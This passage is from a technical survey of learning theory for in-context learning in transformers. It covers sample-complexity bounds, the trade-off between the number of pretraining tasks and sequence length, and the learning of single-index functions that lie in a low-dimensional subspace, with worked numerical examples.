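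The procedure is the *local polynomial estimator*. It gives each example a weight that falls to zero as its scaled distance from the query, (xᵢ − x)/h, grows. It then fits a polynomial, whose degree is a rounded up to an integer, to the outputs by weighted least squares and predicts the polynomial's value at the query. For a = 1 and d = 2, the polynomial is a plane with three coefficients. A plain average is biased when the function slopes and the neighbours lie mostly on one side. The polynomial accounts for the slope and, for larger a, the curvature, which keeps the bias at order h^a.

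The imitating transformer carries this out in three stages:

- Three blocks subtract the query from every input, divide by h and compute the square roots of the weights. Ching and colleagues chose a weight function whose square root is piecewise linear, so that the feed-forward layers can compute it exactly.
- About log n blocks multiply coordinates together to form the polynomial's terms. The error of these products falls exponentially with depth.
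- About log n blocks solve the least-squares problem by gradient descent, one step per block. The gradient is a sum over examples, which is what an attention layer computes.

A few gradient steps are enough because, with high probability, the examples near the query are well spread in every direction. Each step then shrinks the error by a factor that does not depend on n. If each step halves the error, 14 steps reduce it more than 10,000-fold. These steps use the inputs in the prompt, whereas the single attention layer of Wu and colleagues takes one step with the same matrix for every prompt.

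Every example passes through the same weights, so the size of a block does not depend on n. For a = 1 and d = 2, a block has a width of 15, with 360 hidden units and about 12,000 weights. Only the number of blocks grows, in proportion to log n.

#### The three-part bound

Write R for the expected squared error against noisy outputs and σ² for the noise variance. Ching and colleagues show that the minimiser's expected excess risk is at most

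2[R(imitator) − R(local polynomial)] + 2[R(local polynomial) − σ²] + O((log³ n + log n · log T)/T).

The imitation error, in the first bracket, is at most a constant times 1/n. The error of local polynomial regression decreases at the minimax rate. The estimation error comes from the covering number, whose logarithm is of order log³ n + log n · log(1/δ), equivalent to about log n weights with log² n + log(1/δ) digits each.

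The estimation error is no larger than the minimax rate once T is of order n^(2a/(2a+d)) log³ n. The power of n is the reciprocal of the target error, and the cubed logarithm measures the size of the class. In the example with a = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the power of n is 100. The theorem's logarithmic factor is log³(en), where e is the base of natural logarithms, which equals (1 + 9.21)³, or about 1,060. The theorem therefore requires about 106,000 sequences, times an unspecified constant. For this a and d, the logarithmic factor is larger than the power of n until the prompt has about 40 million examples.

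The proof uses linear attention. Ching and colleagues expect similar results for softmax attention with about log² n layers.

#### A simulation far from the theorem's range

They also trained a 12-block linear-attention transformer on random functions with d = 3 and a = 3, and tested it on prompts of 15 to 35 examples. Its error was lower than that of a local cubic fit and fell with n in much the same way. The cubic fit was at a disadvantage because a cubic in three variables has 20 coefficients and the shortest prompts had 15 examples, so a ridge penalty was needed to make the fit possible. As in the earlier comparisons with conventional methods, the transformer could also learn which functions were common.

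The simulation does not test how many sequences are necessary. Training used 32 million sequences from two million functions, while the theorem's formula gives about 1,000 sequences for n = 35, before the unknown constant. The network had about 8.7 million weights, making it much larger than those in the theorem's class. Dividing the number of weights by the number of sequences gives an estimation term of 0.27 before logarithms and constants, so a bound based on the number of weights guarantees little even for a network of this modest size.

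### Why earlier bounds required more sequences

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, reach the same rate, up to a logarithm, with a different construction. A deep network turns each input into m features, and one linear attention layer predicts from them. The layer works like the model of Wu and colleagues, with the features in place of the raw inputs. The ideal features are wavelets, which are small bumps at many positions and scales. For functions of smoothness a, the excess risk is at most of order

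m^(−2a/d) + (m log m)/n + (m² log m)/T.

With more features, the model can represent a function more accurately but has to estimate more coefficients from the prompt. The two effects balance at m = n^(d/(2a+d)) features, which is 100 in the example. The attention matrix then has 100² = 10,000 entries, and learning them to the target accuracy of 0.01 takes about a million sequences. With only 125,000 sequences, the best choice would be about 50 features, which would give an error of about 0.02, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

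The matrix contributes the most to the number of sequences required. Kim and colleagues note that the feature network alone contributes only m log m to the size of the class, so a suitable low-rank matrix could reduce the requirement to about 10,000 sequences in the example.

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, imitate a kernel average, which weights each output in the prompt by exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h²). A softmax attention layer can compute exactly this average once earlier layers have supplied the distances. But their earlier layers use a number of heads proportional to n, and their bound is of order

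nD³/√T + n^(−2a/(2a+d)),

where the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface in D dimensions, and a is at most 1.

The table compares the requirements for a = 1, d = 2 and n = 10,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors of D. Size means the logarithm of the covering number.

| Procedure imitated | Size | Estimation term | Exponent of n in T | T in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | log³ n | size/T | 2a/(2a+d) | 100 |
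| Wavelet fit | n^(2d/(2a+d)) | size/T | (2a+2d)/(2a+d) | 1 million |
| Kernel average, size n | n | √(size/T) | (6a+d)/(2a+d) | 100 million |
| Kernel average, size n² | n² | √(size/T) | (8a+2d)/(2a+d) | 1 trillion |

Ching and colleagues attribute the figure of 100 million to the kernel average. That figure would follow from an estimation term of √(n/T), but the bound that Shen and colleagues prove has n/√T. Their own stated requirement gives a trillion.

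Most of the difference comes from model size. The wavelet model stores features for every region of the input space and a matrix that links every pair of features. The kernel construction adds heads as the prompt gets longer. The local polynomial construction computes the neighbourhood of each query when it processes the prompt, so it can use the same few weights for every query and example. The form of the bound also matters. If the kernel bound had size/T in place of the square root, its requirement would fall from a trillion to ten billion.

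Logarithmic factors also bring the two requirements closer together than they appear in the table. With these factors included, the local polynomial requirement is about 106,000. Ching and colleagues put an extra factor of log n on the wavelet requirement, which makes it about 9 million. The gap is then less than a hundredfold instead of ten-thousandfold, and the unknown constants could increase or reduce it.

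Shen and colleagues describe their rate as minimax, but it would be the best possible only if the outputs were noisy, and theirs contain no noise. Without noise, copying the output of the nearest example has a squared error of order n^(−2a/d), which is 0.0001 in the earlier example, compared with 0.01 for their rate.

Their experiments used functions on a sphere. For fixed prompt lengths, the test error at first fell roughly as 1/√T and then flattened, as the bound predicts. But with the number of tasks fixed, even at 400, the error fell as prompts got longer, although the pretraining term in the bound grows in proportion to n, so the factor n is probably an artefact of the proof. They also compared the final layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel and found an average correlation of 0.86 for prompts of four examples and 0.67 for 32. This is consistent with a kernel method, but any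 rule that favours nearby examples would produce a positive correlation.

### What these theorems leave open

The 106,000 sequences in the example are sufficient but may not be necessary. Someone who knows the value of a could program local polynomial regression directly and reach the minimax rate without pretraining. The sequences are therefore used to find a good procedure within a class of transformers, and a better proof or a smaller class might reduce the number the bound requires.

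Kim and colleagues prove that, for functions of smoothness a, the error of any method that learns from earlier tasks has a lower bound of n^(−2a/(2a+d)), which does not involve T. Some pretraining becomes necessary when every task combines the same unknown building-block functions and these are less smooth than the rate requires. The upper and lower bounds on how much is needed are far apart, and Kim and colleagues leave this gap open. For example, suppose d = 2, the building blocks have smoothness 1, and the target is the rate for smoothness 2 with 1,000 examples. The upper bound requires about 10 million sequences, while the lower bound shows only that at least about ten are needed.

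They also state that in-context learning cannot reach the minimax rate for functions whose roughness is concentrated in a few places, because a pretrained model can't adapt its features to a new task. This is true of their architecture, where the features depend on one input at a time, but it is too broad as a claim about all in-context learning, since the features in a deeper transformer can depend on the whole prompt.

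Like the earlier bounds for empirical risk minimisers, these theorems assume that training finds the minimiser, but the result of Ching and colleagues holds for any transformer in the class whose training loss is within order n^(−2a/(2a+d)) of the minimum, or about 0.01 in the example. The argument needs only a training loss about as low as the imitator's. A trainer could check this roughly by running local polynomial regression on the same sequences.

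### A classification bound without a prompt term

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, derive a bound for classification that falls as T grows while the context length stays fixed. They compare the model's predicted class probabilities with the Bayes predictor's, which are the true probabilities given the prompt. Their excess risk is therefore the Bayes gap under logarithmic loss, with a cap on the penalty for giving a class almost no probability. The bound has no separate term for the number of examples in the prompt because the Bayes predictor's probabilities already reflect the uncertainty that a short prompt leaves about the task.

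Context length still matters, because the proof treats the whole prompt as one long vector. With d input coordinates and c classes, the vector has P = (d + c)(N + 1) entries. If the true probabilities are rarely close to zero and have smoothness b as a function of this vector, the bound is of order

T^(−2b/(2b+P)),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on c. For b = 1, two input coordinates, two classes and four examples, P is 20 and the exponent is −1/11. Halving the bound then takes about 2,000 times as many sequences. With nine examples, it takes about two million times as many.

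Even with four examples in the prompt, reducing this bound tenfold takes 10¹¹ times as many sequences. That rate is too slow to support Liu, Tan and colleagues' suggestion that the bound, together with the practically unlimited tasks in language-model training, explains why a few examples in the prompt are enough. Their matching lower bound covers arbitrary smooth functions of the prompt vector and does not use the fact that all the examples come from one task. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound uses this fact, so its exponent does not worsen as prompts get longer.

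Because the paper treats the prompt this way, an ordinary feed-forward network that reads the flattened prompt has the same rate as a transformer. The bound therefore can't show any benefit from attention.

### Stability as another route

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, base their guarantees on stability rather than on covering numbers, which measure the size of a class of models. Stability means that a small change to the prompt causes only a small change in the predictions. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe their setting as a fixed, finite set of tasks that is the same in pretraining and at test time.

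The average of room readings shows why stability helps. Changing one reading by one degree changes the average of i readings by 1/i. If the training loss includes a prediction after every reading, the change affects all later predictions in the sequence, but the effects add up to only about log N. The loss averages TN predictions, so it moves by at most about (log N)/(TN). A quantity that depends on TN independent readings, each with this little influence, typically fluctuates by about (log N)/√(TN).

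For a given set of tasks, longer sequences therefore make the training loss more reliable. A model that always repeated the first reading would not benefit, because changing that reading would fully affect every later prediction. Stability also does not reduce the other source of randomness, the sampling of tasks.

### Dependent examples and heavy-tailed tasks

Azizian and Hasan include both sources in a bound for new tasks. It covers examples that depend on one another, as words in a document do, and task distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme tasks are more common than under a normal distribution. The bound is on the difference between a trained model's expected loss on new tasks and its training loss, for losses that change at a bounded rate. In the favourable case it is of order

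(log(1/δ))^(3/2) × s√(N/T) × (1 + AN^(1/2) + BN),

where δ is now the probability that the bound fails. The constant s measures how much a change to one example alters the predictions, averaged over the sequence. A measures how strongly the task affects the distribution of the examples, and B how strongly earlier examples affect later ones.

For a model as stable as the plain average, s is about (log N)/N, and apart from logarithms the bound becomes

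1/√(TN) + A/√T + B√(N/T).

These terms come from the randomness of individual examples, the draw of tasks and the dependence between examples. Longer sequences reduce the first, do not change the second and increase the third, because randomness early in a sequence can affect everything after it. Azizian and Hasan expect s to stay roughly constant for typical transformers, which makes the required T much larger. It then has to exceed about N² for independent examples and N³ for dependent ones, or about 4,000 and 260,000 when N = 64.

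Heavy tails leave the rate in T unchanged but make the bound grow faster as the required confidence rises. If only the first q moments of the task distribution are finite and δ is below Te^(−q), the factor (log(1/δ))^(3/2) becomes δ^(−1/q). For example, suppose there are 1,000 tasks whose parameters follow a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. With ten degrees of freedom, q is 9, and going from 95 to 99 per cent confidence multiplies the bound by 1.2. With three degrees of freedom, the tails are much heavier, q is 2, and the same change multiplies the bound by 2.2.

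But heavy tails can help on unusual test tasks. Azizian and Hasan prove that, for an ideal Bayesian learner, the average distance between the true task and the tasks that remain plausible after n examples is at most of order log(1/π)/n, plus a term that hardly depends on the task distribution. Here π is the density of the task distribution at the true task. Ten standard deviations from the centre, log(1/π) is about 51 for a normal distribution but about 10 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. With the t-distribution, the first term therefore falls to a given size with about a fifth as many examples.

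In linear regression experiments with unlimited pretraining tasks, transformers trained on normally distributed tasks did best near the centre of the distribution, and those trained on heavy-tailed tasks did best far from it. With few pretraining tasks, training on heavy-tailed tasks no longer gave an advantage on distant tasks.

The experiments varied dependence by using random processes in which all past values influence the next one, with 32 values per sequence. Cutting the number of pretraining tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a strongly dependent process and barely changed it for a weakly dependent one. This agrees in direction with the theorem, but the experiments do not test its powers of N.

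## Dividing a fixed number of examples between tasks and sequence length

Labelled examples cost money, so someone building a pretraining set may have a fixed number of them, B = TN, to divide into T sequences of N examples each. If every sequence has a new task, having more tasks means having shorter sequences. A million examples could make 10,000 sequences of 100 examples or 100 sequences of 10,000.

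### A bound that balances tasks against length

Liu and colleagues derive an allocation rule from a bound on excess risk. Up to constants, the bound is

T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/D) + n^(−1/D) + 1/N.

Here D is the dimension of an input-output pair, and s is the effective dimension of the meta-distribution. The benchmark is the best predictor in the class for prompts of n examples, where n is at most N. The loss can be any function that changes at a bounded rate, such as absolute error.

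The main terms are Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. For example, if one thermometer measures two rooms whose temperatures differ by three degrees, the two distributions of readings are three degrees apart. The distance between two populations of tasks is defined the same way, except that whole tasks move instead of single examples.

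Liu and colleagues treat the examples in a prompt as an approximation to the task's full distribution. They assume that similar distributions and similar queries lead to similar predictions, and they prove this for transformers with bounded data and weights. Replacing one distribution with another then changes the risk by at most a constant times the distance between them. The proof makes four such replacements:

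- **T tasks for the whole population.** In a population of dimension s, the number of tasks needed to have one within a distance ε of nearly every task grows as ε^(−s). T tasks therefore leave gaps of about T^(−1/s). For linear regression with d unknown coefficients, s is about d.
- **N examples for each task's distribution.** In three or more dimensions, N scattered points leave gaps of about N^(−1/D). For 1,000 points in a unit cube, this is 0.1.
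- **A partial context for the full sequence.** A masked model predicts each output from the other N − 1 examples, which adds 1/N. A left-to-right model sees only the earlier examples, which adds another term of order N^(−1/D) as well as 1/N.
- **n examples for the test task's distribution.** This adds n^(−1/D).

#### Deriving the allocation

The term 1/N is never larger than N^(−1/D), and n does not depend on the pretraining budget. The division therefore matters only through T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/D). With TN fixed, one term falls as the other rises, and up to a constant factor the sum is smallest when they are equal. That requires N = T^(D/s), so T^(1 + D/s) = B, which gives

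T of order B^(s/(s+D)) and N of order B^(D/(s+D)).

Each term is then B^(−1/(s+D)). With B = 1,000,000 and s = D = 3, the rule gives 1,000 sequences of 1,000 examples, and each main term is 0.1. Halving both terms takes 64 times as many examples. A test prompt of 100 examples adds 0.22, more than the two pretraining terms combined.

A more varied population needs more tasks and shorter sequences. With s = 6 and D = 3, the rule gives 10,000 sequences of 100 examples. With s = 3 and D = 21, it gives about six sequences of 178,000 examples, and each term of the bound is 0.56, so the bound guarantees very little. Liu and colleagues show that if the examples lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, that dimension can replace D. If the surface has three dimensions in the case with D = 21, the rule again gives 1,000 sequences of 1,000. The allocation therefore depends heavily on two dimensions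 that a trainer usually doesn't know.

### A bound that favours more tasks

Wakayama and Suzuki's bound has one term that depends only on the total number of examples, TN, and another equal to 1/T, where T is the number of sequences and N is the number of examples in each. For one-dimensional inputs (D = 2) and smoothness a = 1, the first term is (TN)^(−1/2), so with a million examples it is 0.001 however the trainer divides them. The second term is 0.0001 with 10,000 sequences and 0.01 with 100.

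The table gives both bounds for the same budget, leaving out constants and logarithms. The column for Liu and colleagues uses s = D = 3 and adds only the two main pretraining terms.

| Sequences (T) | Examples in each (N) | Liu and colleagues | Wakayama and Suzuki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.0110 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.0011 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.0010 |

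The second bound always falls as tasks replace length, but beyond a few thousand sequences the improvement is negligible.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two proofs treat a short sequence. Wakayama and Suzuki compare the model with a Bayes predictor that sees the same short prompt, so a short sequence is a complete training case. Liu and colleagues treat a short sequence as imprecise information about the task, and this imprecision adds to their bound.

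The proofs also restrict the model differently. Wakayama and Suzuki count the distinguishable models in a class of limited size. Liu and colleagues assume only smoothness, so their proof needs training tasks that closely cover the whole task population, and the error falls as T^(−1/s) instead of 1/T. The proofs also use different losses, and a typical prediction error of 0.1 counts as 0.1 under absolute error but 0.01 under squared error.

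Both results are upper bounds on the error, and the allocation that minimises an upper bound may not minimise the error itself. For example, if the proof overstates how much short sequences increase the error, the rule will make sequences too long.

Wakayama and Suzuki's Bayes gap is an average over prompt lengths from 1 to N, so their figures for different N also describe different tests. The gap at any one length can be up to N times the average. For test prompts of ten examples, the bound on the gap is therefore about 0.01 with sequences of ten examples and 0.11 with sequences of 100. This strengthens the case for short sequences if test prompts are short.

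The average loss used by Jeon and colleagues shows how much this choice of measure matters. If the total number of examples, TN, is fixed, their two excess terms are usually smallest when all the examples are in a single document. The learner then has only one set of task-specific parameters to learn, and the loss covers predictions within that same document, so a low loss is little evidence of low error on new tasks.

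### Is the prompt-length term a real limit?

Liu and colleagues' n^(−1/D) term comes from their proof, which compares the risk on n examples with an idealised risk in which the model sees the task's whole distribution, and then makes the comparison again in reverse. They describe the term as an inference-time error that a larger pretraining budget cannot reduce, but it does not measure how much short prompts limit accuracy. The benchmark already includes that limit, because the best predictor for n examples also sees only n examples.

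With the masked objective and N = n + 1, each training prediction uses exactly n examples, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the test risk. As the number of tasks grows, the model that minimises the training loss approaches the best n-example predictor in the class, and the excess risk goes to zero. The bound still stays above n^(−1/D), so when the training and test lengths match, this term comes from the proof rather than from actual excess risk.

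Accuracy can drop noticeably when test sequences differ in length from the pretraining sequences. A line fitted to one number of room readings shrinks its estimates by the wrong amount when given a different number, and a single linear attention layer has the same weakness.

The allocation rule can therefore be harmful when the trainer knows the test length. For linear regression in 20 equal directions, s is about 20 and D is 21, so the rule divides a million examples into roughly 850 sequences of 1,200. Suppose the signal and noise have equal variance and test prompts have 20 examples. Even with unlimited tasks, a single linear attention layer pretrained on sequences of 1,200 then has an excess error (error above the noise level) of 1.92, which is worse than the 1 from always predicting zero. Dividing the same million examples into sequences of 20 would allow 50,000 tasks and, by the usual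 least-squares approximation, give an excess error of about 0.69.

A model that adjusts to the number of examples can avoid much of this loss. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024) compares a one-layer linear attention model with a one-layer H3 model, which adds a convolutional filter that lets it treat positions differently. Both were trained to minimize average error over all prompt lengths up to a maximum. H3 had a lower average error and was more consistent on longer prompts, so the accuracy lost by covering many lengths depends partly on the architecture.

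Test prompts can also be much longer than the pretraining sequences. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a model that predicts labels in a new table from the table's labelled rows, after pretraining on synthetic tables in three stages. The researchers ranked it against other methods after each stage, with lower ranks being better:

| Stage | Rows per synthetic table | Training steps | Average rank, all tables | Average rank, tables above 10,000 rows |
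|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 500,000 | 9.94 | 14.91 |
| 2 | 400 to 10,240 | 40,000 | 5.69 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 400 to 60,000 | 10,000 | 5.41 | 4.71 |

After the first stage, the model did about as well on large tables as XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, whose average rank was 14.60. The later stages supplied about 9 per cent of the synthetic tables but roughly a third of the rows. The larger gain on large tables suggests that sequence length mattered. But each stage also added training, and no run in the comparison trained on the same number of extra rows in short tables.

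### When the best length does not depend on the budget

The building example has a nearly exact answer. Suppose the learner estimates the mean, the variance between rooms and the thermometer's noise from TN = B readings, then predicts from four readings in a new room. For a large number of rooms, its excess risk over the Bayes predictor is approximately

[(N + 4) + (N + 4)²/(N − 1)] / B.

The first part comes from error in the mean and the second from error in the shrinkage weight. For 10,000 readings, the formula gives:

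| Readings per room (N) | Rooms (T) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.0042 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.0054 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0213 |

The budget only divides the whole expression, so five readings per room is best for any large budget, and any increase should go to more rooms. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, by contrast, N always grows with B.

Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, found the same pattern with MAML, a method that learns good starting weights for a model and then adapts them to each new task by gradient descent. This is not in-context learning, because the weights change for each task, but the trainer still has to choose between more tasks and more examples per task.

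For linear regression with one adaptation step, the test error has been derived for the case where the number of tasks, the examples per task and the dimension are all large. The part of the error that depends on pretraining is a function of the examples per task alone, multiplied by one over the total number of pretraining examples. The best number of examples per task therefore doesn't depend on the total. This has been proved for small adaptation steps.

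The best number is also proportional to the dimension d. If the inputs have variance 1 and the adaptation step has size η, it is approximately

2 × [2(1 + σ²/ν²)]^(1/3) × η^(4/3) × d,

where ν² is the variance that differences between tasks add to the outputs. The factor of 2 is there because half of each task's examples serve for adaptation and half for measuring the result. With 128 dimensions, η = 0.3 and σ² = ν², this gives about 82 examples per task. More noise makes the best number larger, so at a fixed budget noisier tasks should also be fewer.

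In the formula for MAML, the number of test examples only rescales the part of the error that depends on pretraining, so it does not affect the best division of examples between tasks and sequence length. This is specific to MAML, which learns a starting point but keeps a fixed rule for learning from examples. An in-context learner also has to learn that rule, and the best rule depends on n.

Cioba and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks. Each image task had five classes, and at test time the networks adapted using five images per class.

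| Problem | Best number at small budgets | Best number at large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS images | about 20 per class | about 7 per class |
| mini-ImageNet images | about 5 per class | about 10 per class |
| Sine waves | a small number | about 150 per task |

The best number settled at a stable value in all three cases, though it approached that value from above in some cases and from below in others. For images, the accuracy curves were noisy and nearly flat when the total number of examples was large, so moderately changing the division from the best one lowered accuracy only slightly.

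Making the image tasks harder, by mislabelling images or choosing similar classes, raised the number of examples per class that worked best, but only when all tasks were hard. In a mixture of 333 easy and 333 hard tasks with 50,000 images in total, accuracy was slightly higher when the easy tasks had more than half the images. Cioba and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from easy tasks transfers to hard ones.

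In theory, short sequences can also be enough for transformers. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) shows that, with enough tasks, on the order of 1/SNR² examples per task are enough, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If SNR² is 0.1, that is about ten examples, ignoring constants. The paper describes this number as independent of the input dimension d, but that is true only if SNR stays fixed as d grows. In terms of the signal's overall strength R, where R² = d × SNR², the number is d/R². The result gives numbers of tasks and examples that are sufficient, but it does not compare ways of dividing a fixed budget between them.

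### Evidence from other fixed budgets

In image classification, *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) fixes the number of ImageNet pretraining images and varies the number of classes. Performance on later tasks was best with an intermediate number of classes. The paper's theory predicts that the best ratio of classes to images per class does not depend on the size of the dataset. This means the best number of images per class would grow with the dataset, unlike the best sequence length, which is constant.

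If the ratio of classes to images per class is fixed, both grow as the square root of the budget. With a hundred times the budget, the trainer should collect ten times as many classes and ten times as many images of each. Liu and colleagues' rule gives the same growth when s = D, whereas under Cioba and colleagues' result the whole increase goes to tasks. But a class is not a task in the sense used here, because the model learns to tell all the classes apart at once and never has to learn from a prompt.

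None of these experiments trained in-context learners on several divisions of the same total TN and tested them all on the same prompts. Wakayama and Suzuki varied both T and N, but they tested each model at its own sequence length, so two runs with equal TN but different divisions were tested on different problems. Liu and colleagues compared masked with left-to-right models and did not vary the division.

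*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares configurations that use equal amounts of compute rather than equal numbers of examples. The computation in standard attention grows with the square of sequence length, so one sequence of 10,000 examples takes about 100 times as much attention computation as 100 sequences of 100. With a fixed amount of compute, a model can therefore train on fewer examples when sequences are long.

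## When tasks share a low-dimensional structure

Pretraining happens once, but every new task needs its own prompt, so it can make sense to use a huge number of pretraining examples if that means each prompt needs a few less. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* proves that no amount of pretraining improves the worst-case rate when tasks are arbitrary smooth functions, so in that case pretraining can't shorten prompts by much. But if tasks differ in only a few respects, the model can learn everything else during pretraining, and the prompt has to supply only the differences.

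### Single-index tasks

Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, study tasks of the form

y = g(βᵀx) + noise,

where x has d independent standard normal coordinates, β is a vector of length 1, and the *link function* g is a polynomial. These are *single-index* tasks, meaning that the output depends on the input only through its position along one direction, β. Both β and g vary from task to task, but every β lies in the same r-dimensional subspace, with r much smaller than d. For example, a thousand measurements might affect outcomes only through five underlying factors, with each task depending on its own mix of the five. The learner does not know the subspace in advance.

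Three numbers describe how hard a link function is to learn:

- The *degree*, P, is the highest power in g.
- The *information exponent*, Q, is the lowest degree of a non-constant polynomial in βᵀx that correlates with the output. If Q = 1, the average of output times input already points along β. If Q = 2, that average is zero, and the learner has to look at products of pairs of inputs, which are far more numerous.
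- The *generative exponent*, G, is the lowest information exponent that a learner can get by first applying some function to the outputs. For polynomials, it is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise.

These values can differ. The link g(z) = z³ − 3z has degree 3, and Q is also 3 because g(z) correlates with neither z nor z². But G is 1 because the cube of g(z) correlates with z.

Oko and colleagues assume that Q is at least 2, because a linear component would dominate training and hide most of the subspace. A linear attention layer on the raw inputs cannot learn tasks with Q at least 2, because it can learn only the linear component of a link. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* shows that the other components act as extra noise. For y = sin(βᵀx), this noise has a variance of 0.064, and neither more data nor more tasks can remove it.

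### Two training stages

Oko and colleagues therefore put a small network in front of the attention layer. This network turns each input into m features of the form max(0, wᵀx + b), and linear attention predicts from those features. Training has two stages, and every sequence has a new task.

**Finding the subspace.** The feature weights w start at random. Training takes a single gradient step on T₁ sequences of N₁ examples, with a penalty that cancels the starting weights and leaves only the gradient. On average, the gradient for each feature is proportional to the part of its starting vector that lies in the shared subspace, so after one step all the features look mainly at the r relevant directions. Sampling noise points in all d directions, and averaging it away is the expensive part. Up to logarithms, it takes

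T₁ of order d^(Q+1) r^Q and T₁N₁ of order d^(2Q+1) r.

The second condition involves a product, so more tasks allow shorter sequences.

**Fitting the attention matrix.** Training then freezes w, redraws the offsets b, and fits the attention matrix by ridge regression on T₂ new sequences of N₂ examples. This problem is convex, so there is no risk of a bad local minimum. Within the subspace, every task is a polynomial of degree at most P in r variables. It is therefore a weighted sum of about r^P fixed basis functions h_j, which the proof chooses to be uncorrelated with one another. The weight on h_j is the average of h_j(x)y, and the attention layer can estimate it from the prompt:

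prediction at x = Σ_j [average of h_j(x_i)y_i over the prompt] × h_j(x).

A degree-4 polynomial in 64 variables has 814,385 coefficients, while one in 8 variables has 495. If the 8-dimensional subspace is known, only those 495 need to be estimated.

### The risk bound and the prompt-only learner

With 99 per cent probability over pretraining, the expected absolute error exceeds the noise level by at most

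√[ r^(3P)/m + r^(4P) (1/T₂ + 1/N₂ + 1/n) ],

up to constants and logarithms. The ambient dimension d does not appear here, because the model met that cost while finding the subspace. The terms reflect the width of the network, the number and length of the sequences used to fit the attention matrix, and the test prompt. Since 1/N₂ remains however large n becomes, the bound gives little credit for test prompts much longer than those sequences.

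A learner that sees only the test prompt has to search all d dimensions. Kernel methods, which fit a fixed set of functions, need about d^P examples. Small neural networks trained by ordinary gradient descent need d raised to a power proportional to Q. Any prompt-only method needs at least about d examples, because β has d unknown coordinates.

With d = 1,000, r = 5 and a quadratic link (P = Q = 2), finding the subspace takes 25 billion sequences of 200,000 examples each, leaving out constants and logarithms. The prompt factor r^(4P) is about 390,000, which is less than the million examples a kernel method needs but far more than the minimum of 1,000 for prompt-only methods. The theorem guarantees an advantage over every prompt-only method only when d is larger than r^(4P).

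The power 4P is probably higher than necessary. The proof constructs one attention matrix by hand, and r^(2P) examples (625 here) are enough for that matrix. The power doubles when the proof extends this guarantee to the trained matrix.

The experiments show a benefit at much smaller dimensions. Oko and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on links of degree 4. Raising d from 16 to 64 with r = 8 hardly changed the transformer's error at any prompt length, while raising r from 2 to 8 with d fixed increased the number of examples it needed. On cubic links with r = 8 and d = 16 or 32, the transformer needed fewer examples than kernel ridge regression or a two-layer network trained on the prompt, both of which got worse as d grew. Every run in the comparison of dimensions had 100,000 training steps, so the comparison does not test how much pretraining is needed.

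### Finding the direction from the prompt

After pretraining, this model uses the same r^P basis functions for every prompt, which is wasteful because each task has only one relevant direction. A better method would find β first and then fit a function of one variable.

Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*, prove that softmax attention can find it. The weight on each example includes an exponential of its output y. This exponential is a nonlinear function of the outputs, and it lowers the effective information exponent from Q to G. After pretraining, the attention output is approximately

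A + B(βᵀx/√r)^G,

with A and B constant, and a small network turns this number into a prediction. The prompt requirement falls to a power of r that depends on G instead of P.

Nishikawa and colleagues tested a 6-layer GPT-2-style model with the link function z³ − 3z and found that the prompt length needed to reach a fixed error grew roughly as d^1.13 to d^1.16. The corresponding limits are d³ for kernel methods and d^1.5 for methods that use only correlations with the outputs. Because the required length grew with d, this result concerns how efficiently the model finds a direction and provides little evidence about the benefit of a small shared subspace.

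Mamba is a sequence model that reads its input in order and updates an internal state, instead of comparing all positions through attention. Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025) show in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* that Mamba's gate, which controls how much each example changes the state, also transforms the outputs nonlinearly. Their pretraining requirement also depends on G. They assume a simpler kind of subspace, spanned by r of the original input coordinates, and supply all products of pairs of inputs as features.

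The table lists the conditions in these theorems, omitting constants and logarithms. For Oko and colleagues, the pretraining columns cover the search for the subspace, with T at its minimum. The last row comes from *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) by Kuwataka and Suzuki, who also update some of the weights on each test prompt.

| Model | Link function | Sequences (T) | Examples in each (N) | Test prompt (n) |
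|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention on learned features (Oko and colleagues) | varies | d^(Q+1) r^Q | d^Q r^(1−Q) | r^(4P) |
| Softmax attention (Nishikawa and colleagues) | same for all tasks | power of d proportional to Q | power of d proportional to Q | r^(3G/2) |
| Mamba (Oh and colleagues) | same for all tasks | d⁶ r^(3G) | d¹⁶ r^(6G) | r^(3G) |
| Softmax attention with weight updates (Kuwataka and Suzuki) | varies | d^(Q+2) r² | d^(Q+2) r² | r^(G+2) |

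For the link z³ − 3z and r = 8, the entries in the last column are about 69 billion, 23, 512 and 512. Part of this improvement comes from the softmax and Mamba models solving an easier problem. They learn the link function during pretraining and cannot change it afterwards, whereas the model of Oko and colleagues must estimate a new link from each prompt.

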